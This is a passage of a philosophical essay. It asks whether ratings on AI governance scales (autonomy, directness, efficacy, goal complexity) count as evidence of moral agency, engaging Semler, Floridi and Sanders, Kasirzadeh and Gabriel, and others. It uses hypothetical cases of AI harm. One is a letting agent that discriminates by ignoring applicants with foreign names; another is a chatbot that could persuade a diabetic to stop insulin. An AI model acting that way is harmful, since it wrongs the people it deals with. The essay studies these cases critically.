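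Moral understanding requires more than giving each reason the right weight. A person could look up those weights in a moral rulebook and act accordingly without knowing why the rulebook is right. Semler uses a list from the philosopher Alison Hills to describe the abilities this person lacks. They include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case.

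Semler argues that none of this depends on feeling. Drivers press the brake without being aware of each press, and there is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country. Without being in pain, we can know that pain is bad, that people try to avoid it, and that it changes how they behave. A being could learn this in a different way than we do. Semler also points out that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

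The octopus example is less convincing than the others. We may not know what an octopus feels, but we do know what pain is, and Véliz can say that this is what lets us understand the wrong. Semler concedes that the people in such examples are all conscious and that nothing existing today has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative. People who put emotion at the centre of responsibility will also remain unpersuaded. Semler's fallback is that anyone who requires consciousness must explain what feeling adds once a being can do everything else on the list. That seems a fair demand, though it is harder to press for moral understanding than for action or concepts.

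Semler argues in the thesis that today's AI systems aren't moral agents, even if moral agency doesn't require consciousness. They have no mental states, so they can't act in the relevant sense, and they show only a minimal level of moral competence. Semler also holds that every requirement for moral agency must be something we could in principle observe or test, even if nobody has yet designed a good test. If a scale tracked one of the required capacities, its ratings could therefore in principle count as evidence of moral agency.

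### Good and evil without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, remove the mind from the definition altogether. They propose three guidelines for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

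An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no free will, emotions or mental states. Behdadi and Munthe use "independence" instead of "autonomy" when they present these guidelines, because philosophers usually mean something much more demanding by "autonomy".

Whether something meets the guidelines depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner sees it turn away from a chair leg, start in the morning without being touched, and learn over several weeks to avoid the gap under the sofa. At this level, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An engineer who reads its code sees a clock that triggers the morning start and a fixed procedure for updating its map. At the engineer's level, the machine does nothing without a trigger and its rules never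 change.

Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil by a threshold on the observed features. Suppose a program that meets the three guidelines controls a hospital drug pump, and the threshold is the maximum safe dose. The program is morally good if every dose stays within the limit and evil if any dose exceeds it. This makes morality easy to check for software, whose features are often numbers. Most people would still call a program that gave an overdose faulty rather than evil. Semler similarly argues that when we say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, we mean that it isn't doing what it is for, not that it has committed a moral wrong.

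There are serious reasons to leave mental states out of the definition of moral agency. We have no direct access to anyone's mental states, so we already judge whether other people are moral agents by what we can observe. Floridi and Sanders infer that we should define moral agency by observable features. Their definition also covers animals and organisations, and it accommodates harms that are hard to classify. In *Artificial Evil*, they had already argued that software agents can produce harms that don't fit neatly with either moral evils such as war or natural evils such as earthquakes. But Behdadi and Munthe point to another response, from the philosopher Johansson. He allows that moral agency may require mental states and proposes that we treat any being with the usual outward signs as if it had them. That would preserve our everyday judgements without changing the definition.

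The most common objection is that artificial agents aren't responsible for what they do, and so can't be moral agents. Floridi and Sanders reply that "there is clearly more to moral evaluation than just responsibility". Their example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, and so was the source of an evil for which he wasn't responsible. Semler agrees with the general point but not with the example, because Oedipus was plausibly capable of being responsible, and only his ignorance excused him. A stronger example would be someone who lacks the capacity altogether.

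Grodzinsky and colleagues raise a related objection in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They imagine an agent controlled by a table of rules that it can't modify. A user may not be able to tell it from an agent with a mind of its own, but from the designer's point of view its behaviour is settled in advance. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They also argue that the designer remains responsible even if an agent can change so much that nobody can make out the designer's original intentions.

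If a governance score showed that a system was a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense, it would show only that the system could be a source of good or evil. It would not give the developer a reason to blame the system rather than accept blame for what it did.

### Deciding what role a machine should have

Behdadi and Munthe think that supporters of the standard view and their opponents use so many different concepts of moral agency that it is often unclear whether they disagree, and that the debate gives little guidance to people who must decide how to treat actual machines. They therefore suggest asking how far, and in what ways, to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, instead of asking which conditions a machine must meet. For the vase, the question would be whether we ought to demand explanations or amends from a household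 robot that broke it.

Whether to blame a machine is a question about what we should do, so evidence about the machine can't answer it alone. Two people might agree on everything the machine can do and still disagree about whether anyone should blame it, perhaps because one of them thinks blaming it would let its manufacturer off too easily.

Semler mainly worries that the answer might depend on things that shouldn't matter. A cute robot may win a place in our practices that an ugly one with the same abilities doesn't, and companies profit when customers treat their products as people. People inside the moral community have shut out members of oppressed groups because they didn't recognise relationships with them. Relationships can also rest on a mistake. Someone who befriends a voice on the telephone will withdraw her judgement about its moral status when she learns that it was automated,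 and Semler thinks this shows that the underlying capacities mattered all along.

These criticisms mainly target theories that base moral agency on our actual relationships with machines. Behdadi and Munthe ask how machines *should* be included in our practices, so they can reject cuteness as a bad reason for including one. But they would then need to say what the good reasons are, and the machine's capacities are obvious candidates. If capacities are among the good reasons, then deciding how to include machines in our practices still requires asking what conditions a machine must meet.

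### Acting wrongly and acting responsibly

The Oedipus case suggests that "moral agent" may cover two kinds of standing, a possibility Semler develops at length in the thesis. A *deontic* moral agent is one whose acts can be morally right or wrong ("deontic" means "relating to duty"). A *responsible* moral agent can also be accountable for those acts. According to Semler, deontic agency requires the first two capacities on the list above, action and moral concepts, while responsible agency also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

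Lennie, in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and kills animals, and finally a woman, without meaning to. He knows, to some extent, that he has done something wrong. Semler considers his acts wrong but doesn't hold him responsible for them. The same goes for many children. If Suzie punches a classmate, we say she did something wrong but don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. A toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him isn't even a deontic agent, because he has no idea that sharing is right.

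One could object that when we call Suzie's punch wrong, we are only teaching her. Semler replies that we say the same about children we will never meet, who can't learn from it. Another objection is that Suzie is a little bit responsible. Semler answers with a case in which someone coerces an adult, Kanav, into stealing a colleague's dog. The theft is still wrong, but Kanav isn't responsible for it. Semler argues that if someone can do one wrong act without being responsible for it, there could be agents who are never responsible for the wrong they do.

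I find that last step less secure. Kanav can normally respond to moral reasons, which may be part of why we call his act wrong at all. It is hard to see how a being could have a duty to adjust its behaviour to a moral reason if it could never do so.

The distinction matters for the gap in responsibility that machines may leave. Semler imagines a giraffe in charge of security at a bank. If the giraffe takes the money, it does nothing wrong, because it has no idea what stealing is, and the manager who put it there is to blame. If a child is in charge of paying out welfare benefits and shares them unfairly, the child has done something wrong but isn't responsible for it. Whoever appointed the child is to blame for the appointment, but nobody is responsible for the unfair sharing.

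If governance scores showed only that an AI system could act wrongly, the system would be in the position of a child, who can act wrongly without being responsible for it. This would create a gap in responsibility that did not exist when the system was regarded as a badly supervised tool. The scores could help fill that gap only if they were evidence that the system was a responsible moral agent.

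### Degrees and thresholds

The inference from scores to moral agency concluded that a high-scoring system is a moral agent "to that degree". Semler rejects this for deontic agency. An act can be partly wrong, for example if it is right in some respects and wrong in others, but nobody is partly the kind of being whose acts can be wrong. Responsibility does come in degrees, and so do the underlying capacities, which leaves some borderline cases. Similarly, eyesight varies continuously, but a driver either meets the legal standard for a licence or doesn't.

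Semler describes a proposal by Miller and Larson that places human moral agents at one end of a continuum and artefacts such as speed bumps at the other. They claim only that a speed bump has its designers' morally significant intentions built into it, not that it is a moral agent. Semler doubts that better technology moves a machine towards the human end, and borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison that learning to climb taller trees doesn't bring anyone closer to reaching the moon.

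Floridi and Sanders's threshold does a different job. It separates good agents from evil ones and doesn't determine which things are agents.

On a view like Miller and Larson's, a rise from level two to level three might mean that a system had become more of a moral agent, provided that the levels matched degrees of moral agency. Nobody has shown that they do, and the levels are only ranks. On Semler's view, a higher level could at most make it more likely that the system had crossed the threshold for moral agency, since systems past that threshold don't differ in how much moral agency they have.

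### The inference with its linking premise

With the claim fixed, we can restate the inference so that it no longer depends on the word "agency":

1. This system, in this configuration, has a high level on a certain dimension of a governance scale.
2. A high level on that dimension indicates a certain capacity.
3. Moral agency, on a stated account, requires that capacity.
4. So the level is some evidence that the system meets one requirement of moral agency on that account.

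Line 2 is the linking premise, which the original inference left out. The conclusion is also weaker than before. A system might meet one requirement and fail all the others, so concluding that it *is* a moral agent would take evidence that it meets every requirement of the chosen account.

What the scores would have to indicate depends on that choice:

| Account | What high scores would have to indicate |
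|---|---|
| Mind required (Keshet, Himma, Véliz) | The system has feelings, or states that mean something to the system itself, and can make its actions its own |
| Four capacities (Semler) | The system acts on beliefs and desires, has moral concepts, responds to moral reasons and understands them |
| No mind required (Floridi and Sanders) | The system responds to stimuli, changes without them and can change its own rules, and its actions can cause good or evil |
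| Role in our practices (Behdadi and Munthe) | We ought to include the system in practices such as blaming, which also takes a moral argument |

Test theory, the study of how to interpret test results, offers a way to examine the linking premise. Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, developed the argument-based approach to validity, in which one validates a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, rather than the test itself. The person who proposes the use first sets out every step from the test performance to the decision, then checks whether there is good evidence for each.

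Suppose a university uses a mathematics test to decide which new students can go straight into calculus. In Kane's terms, the argument for this use has four steps. The university turns a student's answers into a mark (scoring), infers from the mark how the student would do on other questions of the same kind (generalisation), infers how the student will cope with the calculus course (extrapolation), and then places the student (decision). A bank that wanted to use the same marks to hire cashiers could keep the evidence for scoring and generalisation. However well the test placed students, the bank would need new evidence that the marks predict honesty and care with customers, and a new reason for hiring people on that basis.

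Using governance scales as evidence of moral agency is much like the bank's plan. Whether a rating is used for oversight or as evidence of moral agency, a rater has to match facts about a system to a level, and the level has to hold beyond the configuration the rater examined. For oversight, the next step is to infer from the level what harm the system could do without supervision, in order to decide how closely to watch it. For moral agency, the next step is the linking premise, and the decision may be whom to blame. Good evidence that a scale helps regulators match oversight to risk therefore supports only the oversight argument. A high rating could justify monitoring a system closely without showing whether the system can answer for what it does.

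### Constituents, preconditions and correlates

A dimension can be relevant to moral agency in three ways, and each requires different support for the linking premise. None of the examples below involves a machine.

A *constituent* is part of moral agency itself. Someone who sees that a stranger's pain is a reason not to push past her is exercising one such part, at least on Semler's account. If we can show that a being has this ability, we have shown that it has one part of moral agency, though it may lack the others.

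A *precondition* of moral agency is something it requires but that isn't part of it. To keep a promise made on Monday, a person has to remember it on Friday. A being with no memory could hardly be answerable for its promises, so a complete lack of memory would be strong evidence against moral agency. Having a memory is much weaker evidence for it, since a dog can remember where it buried a bone.

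A *correlate* merely tends to accompany moral agency. Height is a correlate among humans, so it gives some evidence of who is a moral agent. But it is evidence only within a population where height and moral agency go together. A horse is taller than most children, but its height is no evidence that it is a moral agent. Semler warns that because some features, such as moral emotions, accompany moral agency in humans, we may wrongly assume that they always do.

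Whether a feature is a constituent, a precondition or a correlate of moral agency depends on the account. Véliz treats some capacity to feel as necessary for moral agency. Semler argues that feeling accompanies moral agency in humans and often helps them act well, but that another kind of agent could do without it. Floridi and Sanders's guidelines don't mention feeling. Anyone who wants to place a governance dimension in one of these categories first has to say which account they are using.

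## Comparing autonomy, underspecification and directness of impact with self-government

Autonomy, underspecification and directness of impact all concern how far a system works independently of people. A system that ranks high on all three needs little supervision, gets few instructions about how to do its task, and affects the world without a human checking its output first. That sounds like a person who governs herself. Accounts of moral agency that require a mind also require something close to self-government. For Himma, a moral agent chooses its acts freely, and for Keshet, it can make its actions its own.

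Self-government, in this sense, means acting on reasons or principles that one can assess and endorse or reject. A woman governs herself if she keeps a promise because she thinks people should be able to rely on each other, and would break it to drive an injured neighbour to hospital. A river reaches the sea without supervision or instructions, but it doesn't act on reasons. Floridi and Sanders's "autonomy" also differs from self-government, since it requires only the ability to change state without a stimulus.

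### A ladder made for drivers

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard for driving automation, also known as J3016. For the most part, they replaced the driver with a principal and driving with tasks in general. At SAE level 2, a car combines several automated functions but the driver must remain engaged, and at A.2, a system does a range of tasks but its principal must remain engaged and ready to take control. At SAE level 4, the car does all the driving under specific conditions, and at A.4, a system does all tasks alone in certain circumstances.

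*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), which rates AI agents by inspecting their code, says that the SAE levels differ in how restricted the driving environment is, who is responsible for the advanced parts of driving, and how much a human oversees the car. The last two describe the human's share of the work. SAE International also leaves out systems that only warn the driver of hazards, because they neither automate any driving nor change the driver's role in it. An alarm could detect a child behind a parked van sooner than any driver and still not raise the car's level, because the level rises only when the driver has less to do.

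In the SAE magazine Mobility Engineering, a specialist named Nicols explains that SAE's J3016 has deprecated the term "autonomous" from the start because people might think that autonomous vehicles had "their own decision-making process, almost like a self-governance". Nicols considers this inappropriate for the automated systems that companies are developing.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel return to the word "autonomy", but they use it for the capacity to act without external direction or control. They acknowledge a more demanding idea, noting that a dog simply eats when it is hungry, while a person can ask why she eats under stress and decide to eat more mindfully. Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt have treated this capacity to reflect on one's own desires as the mark of a distinctive kind of agency, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels don't require it.

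Chan and colleagues' factory robots, which are autonomous but lack agency even in the thin sense that their scale uses, show how different autonomy is from self-government. A robot that welds car doors all night in an empty building meets the definition of autonomy that Chan and colleagues quote from the roboticist George Bekey, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". Even after a year without an operator, it would have no view about whether the doors were worth welding. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar case in software, an agent whose only tool is a calculator and that does many sums in the background with nobody watching.

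To place a system high on the autonomy ladder is therefore to claim that it can do most or all of its tasks without direction. This might indicate a capacity for self-government, but it isn't part of that capacity, as the welding robot shows. Self-government does seem to require a little independence. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast a self-driving car with a remote-controlled one that needs constant human input to move. If someone else steers every movement a thing makes, it's hard to see any of those movements as its own acts.

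A system meets that precondition near the bottom of the scale, as would dogs and vacuum cleaners. The higher levels are at most correlates of moral agency rather than preconditions, since supervised people can be moral agents. Among humans the correlation exists because parents and employers tend to give more freedom to people who have shown good judgement. But companies usually give machines more freedom because the machines have become reliable or because supervision is expensive.

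### Discretion over means

A high level of underspecification means that a system can reach a goal without being told how. This might indicate a capacity for judgement, and in particular for responsiveness to moral reasons in Semler's sense, because a system with no instructions about method has to decide what to do.

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to let a flat. In a highly specified version of this task, she tells it to post a particular advert on a particular website, offer viewings in the order in which people write, and send her the names of everyone who comes. If the agent does all this, she learns that it can follow a list of instructions.

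In a second version, she writes only "Find a reliable tenant by 1 June". Now the agent has to choose where to advertise, how much rent to ask, and whom to recommend. If a good tenant signs in May, the landlord learns that the agent can work out the means to an end, which the first version could not have shown her. But suppose the agent notices that applicants with foreign names take longer to produce their documents, and stops answering them. Another agent might notice the same thing but keep answering everyone, because ignoring these applicants would be unfair. Both agents found a tenant without being told how, so they deserve the same rating for underspecification, although only the second has shown any sign of responding to a moral reason.

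The second agent's fairness might come from a rule that its developer wrote. The landlord could learn more by varying the case, for example to see whether the agent also noticed an unfairness that no rule mentioned. The result of such a test wouldn't affect the agent's rating for underspecification.

So far the agent has only chosen means. Now suppose the flat is empty because the landlord illegally evicted a family, who are trying to get it back. Someone with judgement about ends might refuse to rent it to anyone else. But underspecification concerns only how a system reaches a goal that someone gives it, and an agent that refused would not find a tenant. Refusing could not raise the agent's rating for underspecification, and a rater who counted only finished tasks would lower it.

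Most moral questions are about means. Few people have wicked goals, and people more often go wrong by lying or cutting corners in pursuit of ordinary ones. Discretion over means therefore gives a system the opportunity to show moral judgement. But the instruction provides that opportunity, and a rating of how well the system used it to finish the task doesn't measure whether the system used it morally.

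The ability to find means to an end is plausibly a precondition of moral agency. Aleks, who ought to walk home without injuring anyone, has to be able to work out another route. But a satellite navigation system can also find another route, so the ability is only weak evidence of moral agency.

### Who acts last

A high level of directness means that no human stands between a system's actions and their effects. This might seem to show that the actions are the system's own.

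Suppose a city uses a program to decide parking appeals. At first, a clerk reads each recommendation and presses a button to send the letter. Later, the city removes the clerk and the letters go out automatically. The program's impact is now much more direct, but it processes each appeal exactly as before. The only letters that change are those the clerk would have stopped. If anyone in the office could have seen that a driver deserved mercy because she had stopped to help a choking child, it was probably the clerk. The city has removed someone who could weigh reasons without giving the program that ability.

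Johnson's version of the standard view requires that an agent's own beliefs, desires and similar states directly cause the event. Directness of impact doesn't measure this, because it concerns what happens between the action and its effect, while Johnson's condition concerns what leads to the action. A landmine has very direct impact, since nobody intervenes between the footstep and the explosion, but it has no beliefs or desires.

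Directness is not a precondition of moral agency either, and is at best a weak correlate of it, because people often do wrong through others. A man who gets his brother locked up by lying to a doctor about him acts through the doctor but is still to blame. Some causal influence may be necessary for doing harm, but it can pass through any number of people.

Chan and colleagues think that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness among their four characteristics. They compare an agent's principal to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. In the same way, the city would still be accountable for letters that no clerk had read.

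### What a changed setting changes

An agent's levels on these dimensions depend partly on what its deployer allows. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a "deliberate design decision" and illustrate this by imagining versions of one agent that differ in autonomy but have the same model, tools and environment. In each version, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

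At L1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. Feng and colleagues note that the agent may be able to plan the research itself, even though the user does it at this level. At L2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. At L3, the agent plans and does most of the research, and consults her about what to read more closely. By L5, she only observes. The developer has moved the agent from L1 to L5 without giving it a new ability.

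If a high level meant moral agency, the developer could create a moral agent by removing the consultations and destroy it by putting them back. The argument against reading the levels this way has three premises:

1. A system's level depends partly on the permissions its deployer grants.
2. A deployer can change those permissions without changing how the system recognises or weighs reasons.
3. Whether the system is a moral agent depends on capacities such as these, and not on its permissions.

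A system's level can therefore change while its moral agency stays the same, so a change of level isn't enough to show a change in moral agency. This doesn't show that the system lacks moral agency.

Real products can also be given more or less autonomy without a change of model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose whether to approve its actions one by one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study available from The Greek Courier, reported that users had to approve each action by default. Auto mode later replaced manual approval as the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users can also switch modes in the middle of a job while the same model keeps running.

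A car's SAE automation level can change during a single journey. Streetsblog SF's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) points out that the levels apply to a vehicle's features, which drivers can usually turn on and off. A car might have a level-four feature that works only on motorways. If the levels measured moral agency, the car would have less of it after leaving the motorway.

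In The Drive's *How the Language of Self-Driving Is Killing Us*, a developer recalls investigators asking what automation level his self-driving car was after it crashed. He replied that a car's level during testing differs from its level at deployment, and that they should judge his by its testing level. His answer helps determine whether a human should have been watching, but it would be odd evidence of whether the car itself was to blame.

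The argument applies most clearly to autonomy and directness. Underspecification is defined by what a system *can* accomplish, so writing more detailed instructions doesn't necessarily lower it. The wording of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ladder is mixed, since A.4 mentions both what a system can do independently and the oversight its principal maintains. But they also say that changes in deployment can significantly change a system's profile, so it is hard to read their levels as pure measures of ability.

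### Whether permission reveals a capacity

A defender of the inference could reply that permission reveals a capacity the system already had, as opening a cage reveals that a bird can fly. Sensible deployers give freedom only to systems that can handle it, so a high level would be evidence of that capacity.

This reply succeeds only if permissions track capacities reasonably well and those capacities are relevant to moral agency.

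The first condition holds only partly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates its AI agents on two five-level scales, one for what they can do and one for what they may do. One system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, rates four for capability because it can divide up a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and coordinate several specialised agents to carry it out. ExxonMobil lets it work only at permission level three, where a human approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The paper adds that the company could also run it at level two, where it would only make recommendations, without reassessing its capability. A second system, which advises engineers on oil wells, rates three for capability and two for permission, partly because installing the wrong equipment down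 a well can't be undone.

In both cases, the permission was lower than the capability because of risk, so a low permission is poor evidence of low ability. A high permission is better evidence of high ability, because ExxonMobil's scheme caps permission at the capability level. But Zheng and colleagues allow that a less capable system may get more freedom if its job is narrow enough, as the calculator agent does.

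Permissions also depend on the people who grant them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. Anthropic concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. Some of the increase in autonomy may therefore come from users learning to trust the product.

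The reply does worse on the second condition. ExxonMobil's fourth level of capability covers reasoning, multi-step planning and coordinating tools. None of these is a moral capacity, and a system could have all of them without recognising that it was wronging someone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. If we corrected the autonomy levels for permissions, they would measure how well the system does its tasks, which is useful to an employer but isn't evidence of moral agency.

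Sometimes an agent that shows more signs of moral agency may even rank lower on autonomy. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent with many tools may choose to ask its user for feedback, which gives it less autonomy than the unsupervised calculator. Suppose the letting agent notices that it has been ignoring applicants with foreign names and asks the landlord whether this is fair. It has shown some sign of recognising a moral problem, but because it involved the user, it ranks lower on autonomy than an agent that noticed nothing and carried on.

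Giving a system more freedom can still help us learn about it, because we can watch what it does. If an agent repeatedly rejected effective methods that would have wronged someone, in varied cases and without being told to, that would be some evidence that it responds to moral reasons. But this evidence would come from the agent's choices, so an agent that could only propose steps for a human to approve could provide much of it too.

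### Values that come from training

Formosa and colleagues reject the inference on different grounds, arguing that current AI systems lack genuine autonomy, whatever permissions they have. They accept that a self-driving car has *machine autonomy*, which they define, following Etzioni and Etzioni, as the ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its environment without real-time human input. They place this at the bottom of a spectrum that runs up to the full autonomy of some mature humans.

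Formosa and colleagues think full autonomy requires an agent to set its own goals, have a real choice among worthwhile options, and be able to examine and revise the values that guide it. They illustrate the second requirement with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, who isn't directing his life because his only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They argue that current AI systems can weigh options against criteria someone else supplied, but cannot place their decisions within values they have critically endorsed.

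Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppressive socialisation. Someone raised to believe that she deserves no say in her own life might sincerely endorse that belief, and some philosophers deny that her endorsement makes her autonomous. On their view, AI systems are in a similar position because developers impose values on them through training and feedback, and the systems can't critically revise those values. A language model can write "I respect myself", but they think it lacks the self-understanding needed to develop self-respect.

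A functionalist could accept these requirements but deny that they exclude machines. On this view, a state counts as endorsing a value if it results from comparing the value with other considerations, can give way to a good objection, and affects the agent's later actions. The origin of a value wouldn't settle whether it is the agent's own, since nobody chooses their early moral education. Someone raised to keep promises can make that value her own by thinking about it later.

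If trained-in values disqualify a machine but an ordinary upbringing doesn't disqualify a person, there must be some further difference. Formosa and colleagues name one, the machine's inability to revise its values. But this is a claim about how the system works, and they support it largely by describing current AI as confined to pre-programmed objectives. That description fits AlphaGo much better than a language model, which receives a different goal with almost every request. They could reply that taking goals from users isn't the same as setting one's own. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the model can assess the goals it is given.

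Building on James Moor's classification of ethical machines, Formosa and colleagues describe a toaster whose designers added a light to warn people when it is hot. The toaster isn't a moral agent, because it doesn't turn on the light as a result of moral deliberation. But they concede to functionalists that a much more advanced system without consciousness might be a limited moral agent if it could identify moral considerations, weigh competing principles and make ethically grounded decisions in a wide range of new cases. These are all things a system does, so a functionalist could adopt the list unchanged. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that people who think moral deliberation requires consciousness would reject it.

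The functionalist answer shows only that a machine could govern itself. To show that a particular machine does, one would need evidence that it is organised in the right way. For example, it might give up a value after hearing a good objection, keep it after a bad one, and act accordingly in later, unrelated tasks. The last condition is hard for language models to meet because they generally keep the same parameters from one conversation to the next, so a change of mind would be lost unless a memory preserved it. A system at A.5 could run without oversight for years on values it had never examined. The single spectrum that Formosa and colleagues describe can therefore mislead, since by their own criteria a system doesn't get closer to full autonomy just by needing less supervision.

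### Agency as a status that people grant

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject the assumption, shared by the functionalist and Formosa and colleagues, that agency is a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people ascribe to each other, and sometimes to things, as part of holding them accountable. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn (2001), who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They criticise Chan and colleagues for treating agency as something a system can have more or less of, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for relying uncritically on definitions from AI research.

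To support this, Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions of agents from the 1990s, using a grid based on work by Enfield and Kockelman. One half of the grid covers *flexibility*, which means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. The other half covers *accountability*, which means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. All six definitions include control and design. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any part of accountability, because he thought an agent might be expected to return a favour.

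Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and revoked a limited licence for driverless cars. If agency is a status that people grant, the state gave the cars some agency and then took it away. Timaite and Castelle can therefore accept the consequence that was presented as absurd in the argument from permissions. But this kind of agency is more like a driving licence than a capacity to weigh reasons. Someone who loses her licence loses the right to drive but is no less able to tell right from wrong. Timaite and Castelle themselves distinguish accountability from responsibility, which they associate with individual morality.

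Their view doesn't support inferring moral agency from scores either. If agency depends on how people hold things accountable, a level that measures how little supervision a system needs can't establish that the system is an agent. They also warn that describing products as increasingly agentic may help companies avoid liability for what the products do.

Timaite and Castelle have difficulty explaining when an ascription is mistaken. They suggest asking whether users would blame an agent for failing, consider it answerable, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think these questions sound absurd for present systems, but a lonely user might sincerely answer yes to all three about a simple chatbot. Semler's case of the woman who befriends an automated voice on the telephone suggests that such a user could be wrong. To explain why, Timaite and Castelle would probably have to appeal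 to what the chatbot can and can't do, which would make the properties of the individual system relevant again.

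## Comparing efficacy, goal complexity and generality with moral capacities

Efficacy, goal complexity and generality concern a system's power and competence. They look more promising than autonomy as signs of moral agency, because moral agents usually have some of each. A doctor can harm her patients, balances several aims in treating them, and understands much besides medicine. But these abilities also make her good at her job, and a machine might have them without being morally responsible for what it does.

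### Efficacy as a measure of stakes

When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy, they weight a system's control over its environment by how consequential the environment is "from the vantage point of human life and well-being". They say the values in their matrix represent potential impact and the risk that comes with it. An efficacy level therefore mostly indicates what is at stake when the system acts.

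A program that opens and closes the gates of a dam would rate E.2 for efficacy when run on a simulated river, where it has intermediate impact, and E.4 when connected to a real dam. It reads the water level and chooses a gate position the same way in both settings, but at the real dam its mistakes can flood a town.

Connecting the program to the real dam makes it much more important to know whether it is a moral agent, because people will want to know whom to blame if the town floods. But the connection is no evidence that the program is a moral agent. Someone who gave it a one-in-twenty chance of being one when it ran on a simulated river should give it the same chance now. Similarly, the danger of an operation gives a hospital more reason to check a surgeon's qualifications, but it is no evidence that the surgeon has them. The argument from permissions applies here too, since a developer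 can raise a system's efficacy just by attaching a tool.

Power affects what a moral agent ought to do. If a child is drowning, a strong swimmer on the beach may have a duty to go in, while someone who can't swim only has to call for help. A motorised lifebuoy might reach the child faster than the swimmer, but if its battery ran out halfway, few people would say it had failed in its duty. The swimmer's strength gives her a duty only because she is already a moral agent.

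High efficacy isn't a precondition of moral agency either. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* grades agency on five dimensions, one of which is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's mediation. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate with their eyes but can't otherwise move, have diminished agency in this respect. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, a woman with the syndrome would probably rate E.2 or E.3, below a Waymo car, because her environment is mediated. Yet she can lie to her brother about her will or break a friend's confidence. Even E.0 would not rule out moral agency. A patient whom a drug has paralysed for an hour but not put to sleep can't affect anything during that time, but she is still a moral agent.

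Efficacy counts for more on Floridi and Sanders's account, where the power to cause good or evil is part of what makes something a moral agent. But the account sets no minimum amount of good or evil. A pump that can give one patient a fatal dose and a program that controls a city's water both meet this condition, so a higher efficacy level adds no evidence. A low level rules out little, since a chatbot rated E.2 can persuade a diabetic to stop taking insulin. The account also requires interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which the efficacy matrix doesn't measure. Efficacy can therefore support only one part of the case for moral agency, even on the account most favourable to it.

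### Balancing aims and keeping constraints

Goal complexity comes closer to moral thought. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a goal as more complex if the system has to balance several objectives, as a search drone does when it tries to cover a large area while saving energy and avoiding hazards. They also count a goal as more complex if it includes constraints, as in "achieve X without letting Y happen".

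Many duties require pursuing a goal within constraints. Aleks should get home without injuring anyone, and a politician should win votes without lying. A being that could pursue only one goal at a time, regardless of anything else, could not fulfil such duties, so a modest amount of goal complexity is plausibly a precondition of moral agency. But it is weak evidence of moral agency, because even a washing machine can heat its water without letting it go above 40 degrees.

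The important question is whether the system treats the constraint as a reason or only as a limit. A limit removes some options, while a reason counts against an option without necessarily ruling it out. Someone who grasps the reason understands the concern behind it, so she can recognise it in a case that nobody listed and notice when it no longer applies. If something more important overrides it, she can also see that she may owe someone an apology.

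Balancing considerations raises the same question. Among a Waymo car's subgoals, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list compliance with traffic rules alongside route planning and obstacle avoidance. If a designer told the car to balance speed and comfort against tyre wear instead of safety, and this was equally hard, the car would be terrible but would still rate GC.4. The level depends on how many considerations the system handles and how hard they are to reconcile, not on whether any of them is moral or whether the system understands why safety should outweigh comfort.

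### Three limits on one delivery schedule

A haulage company tells an AI agent to deliver forty orders by Friday. The agent has to divide the orders among the drivers, put the stops in order, and balance fuel against time. The quickest schedule gives the Thursday night run to a driver called Marta. There are three versions of the task, and in each of them something rules this out:

- Marta's night rate would push the week's costs over budget.
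- The run would take her past the legal limit on driving hours.
- The company has promised her Thursday night off so that she can sit with her dying father.

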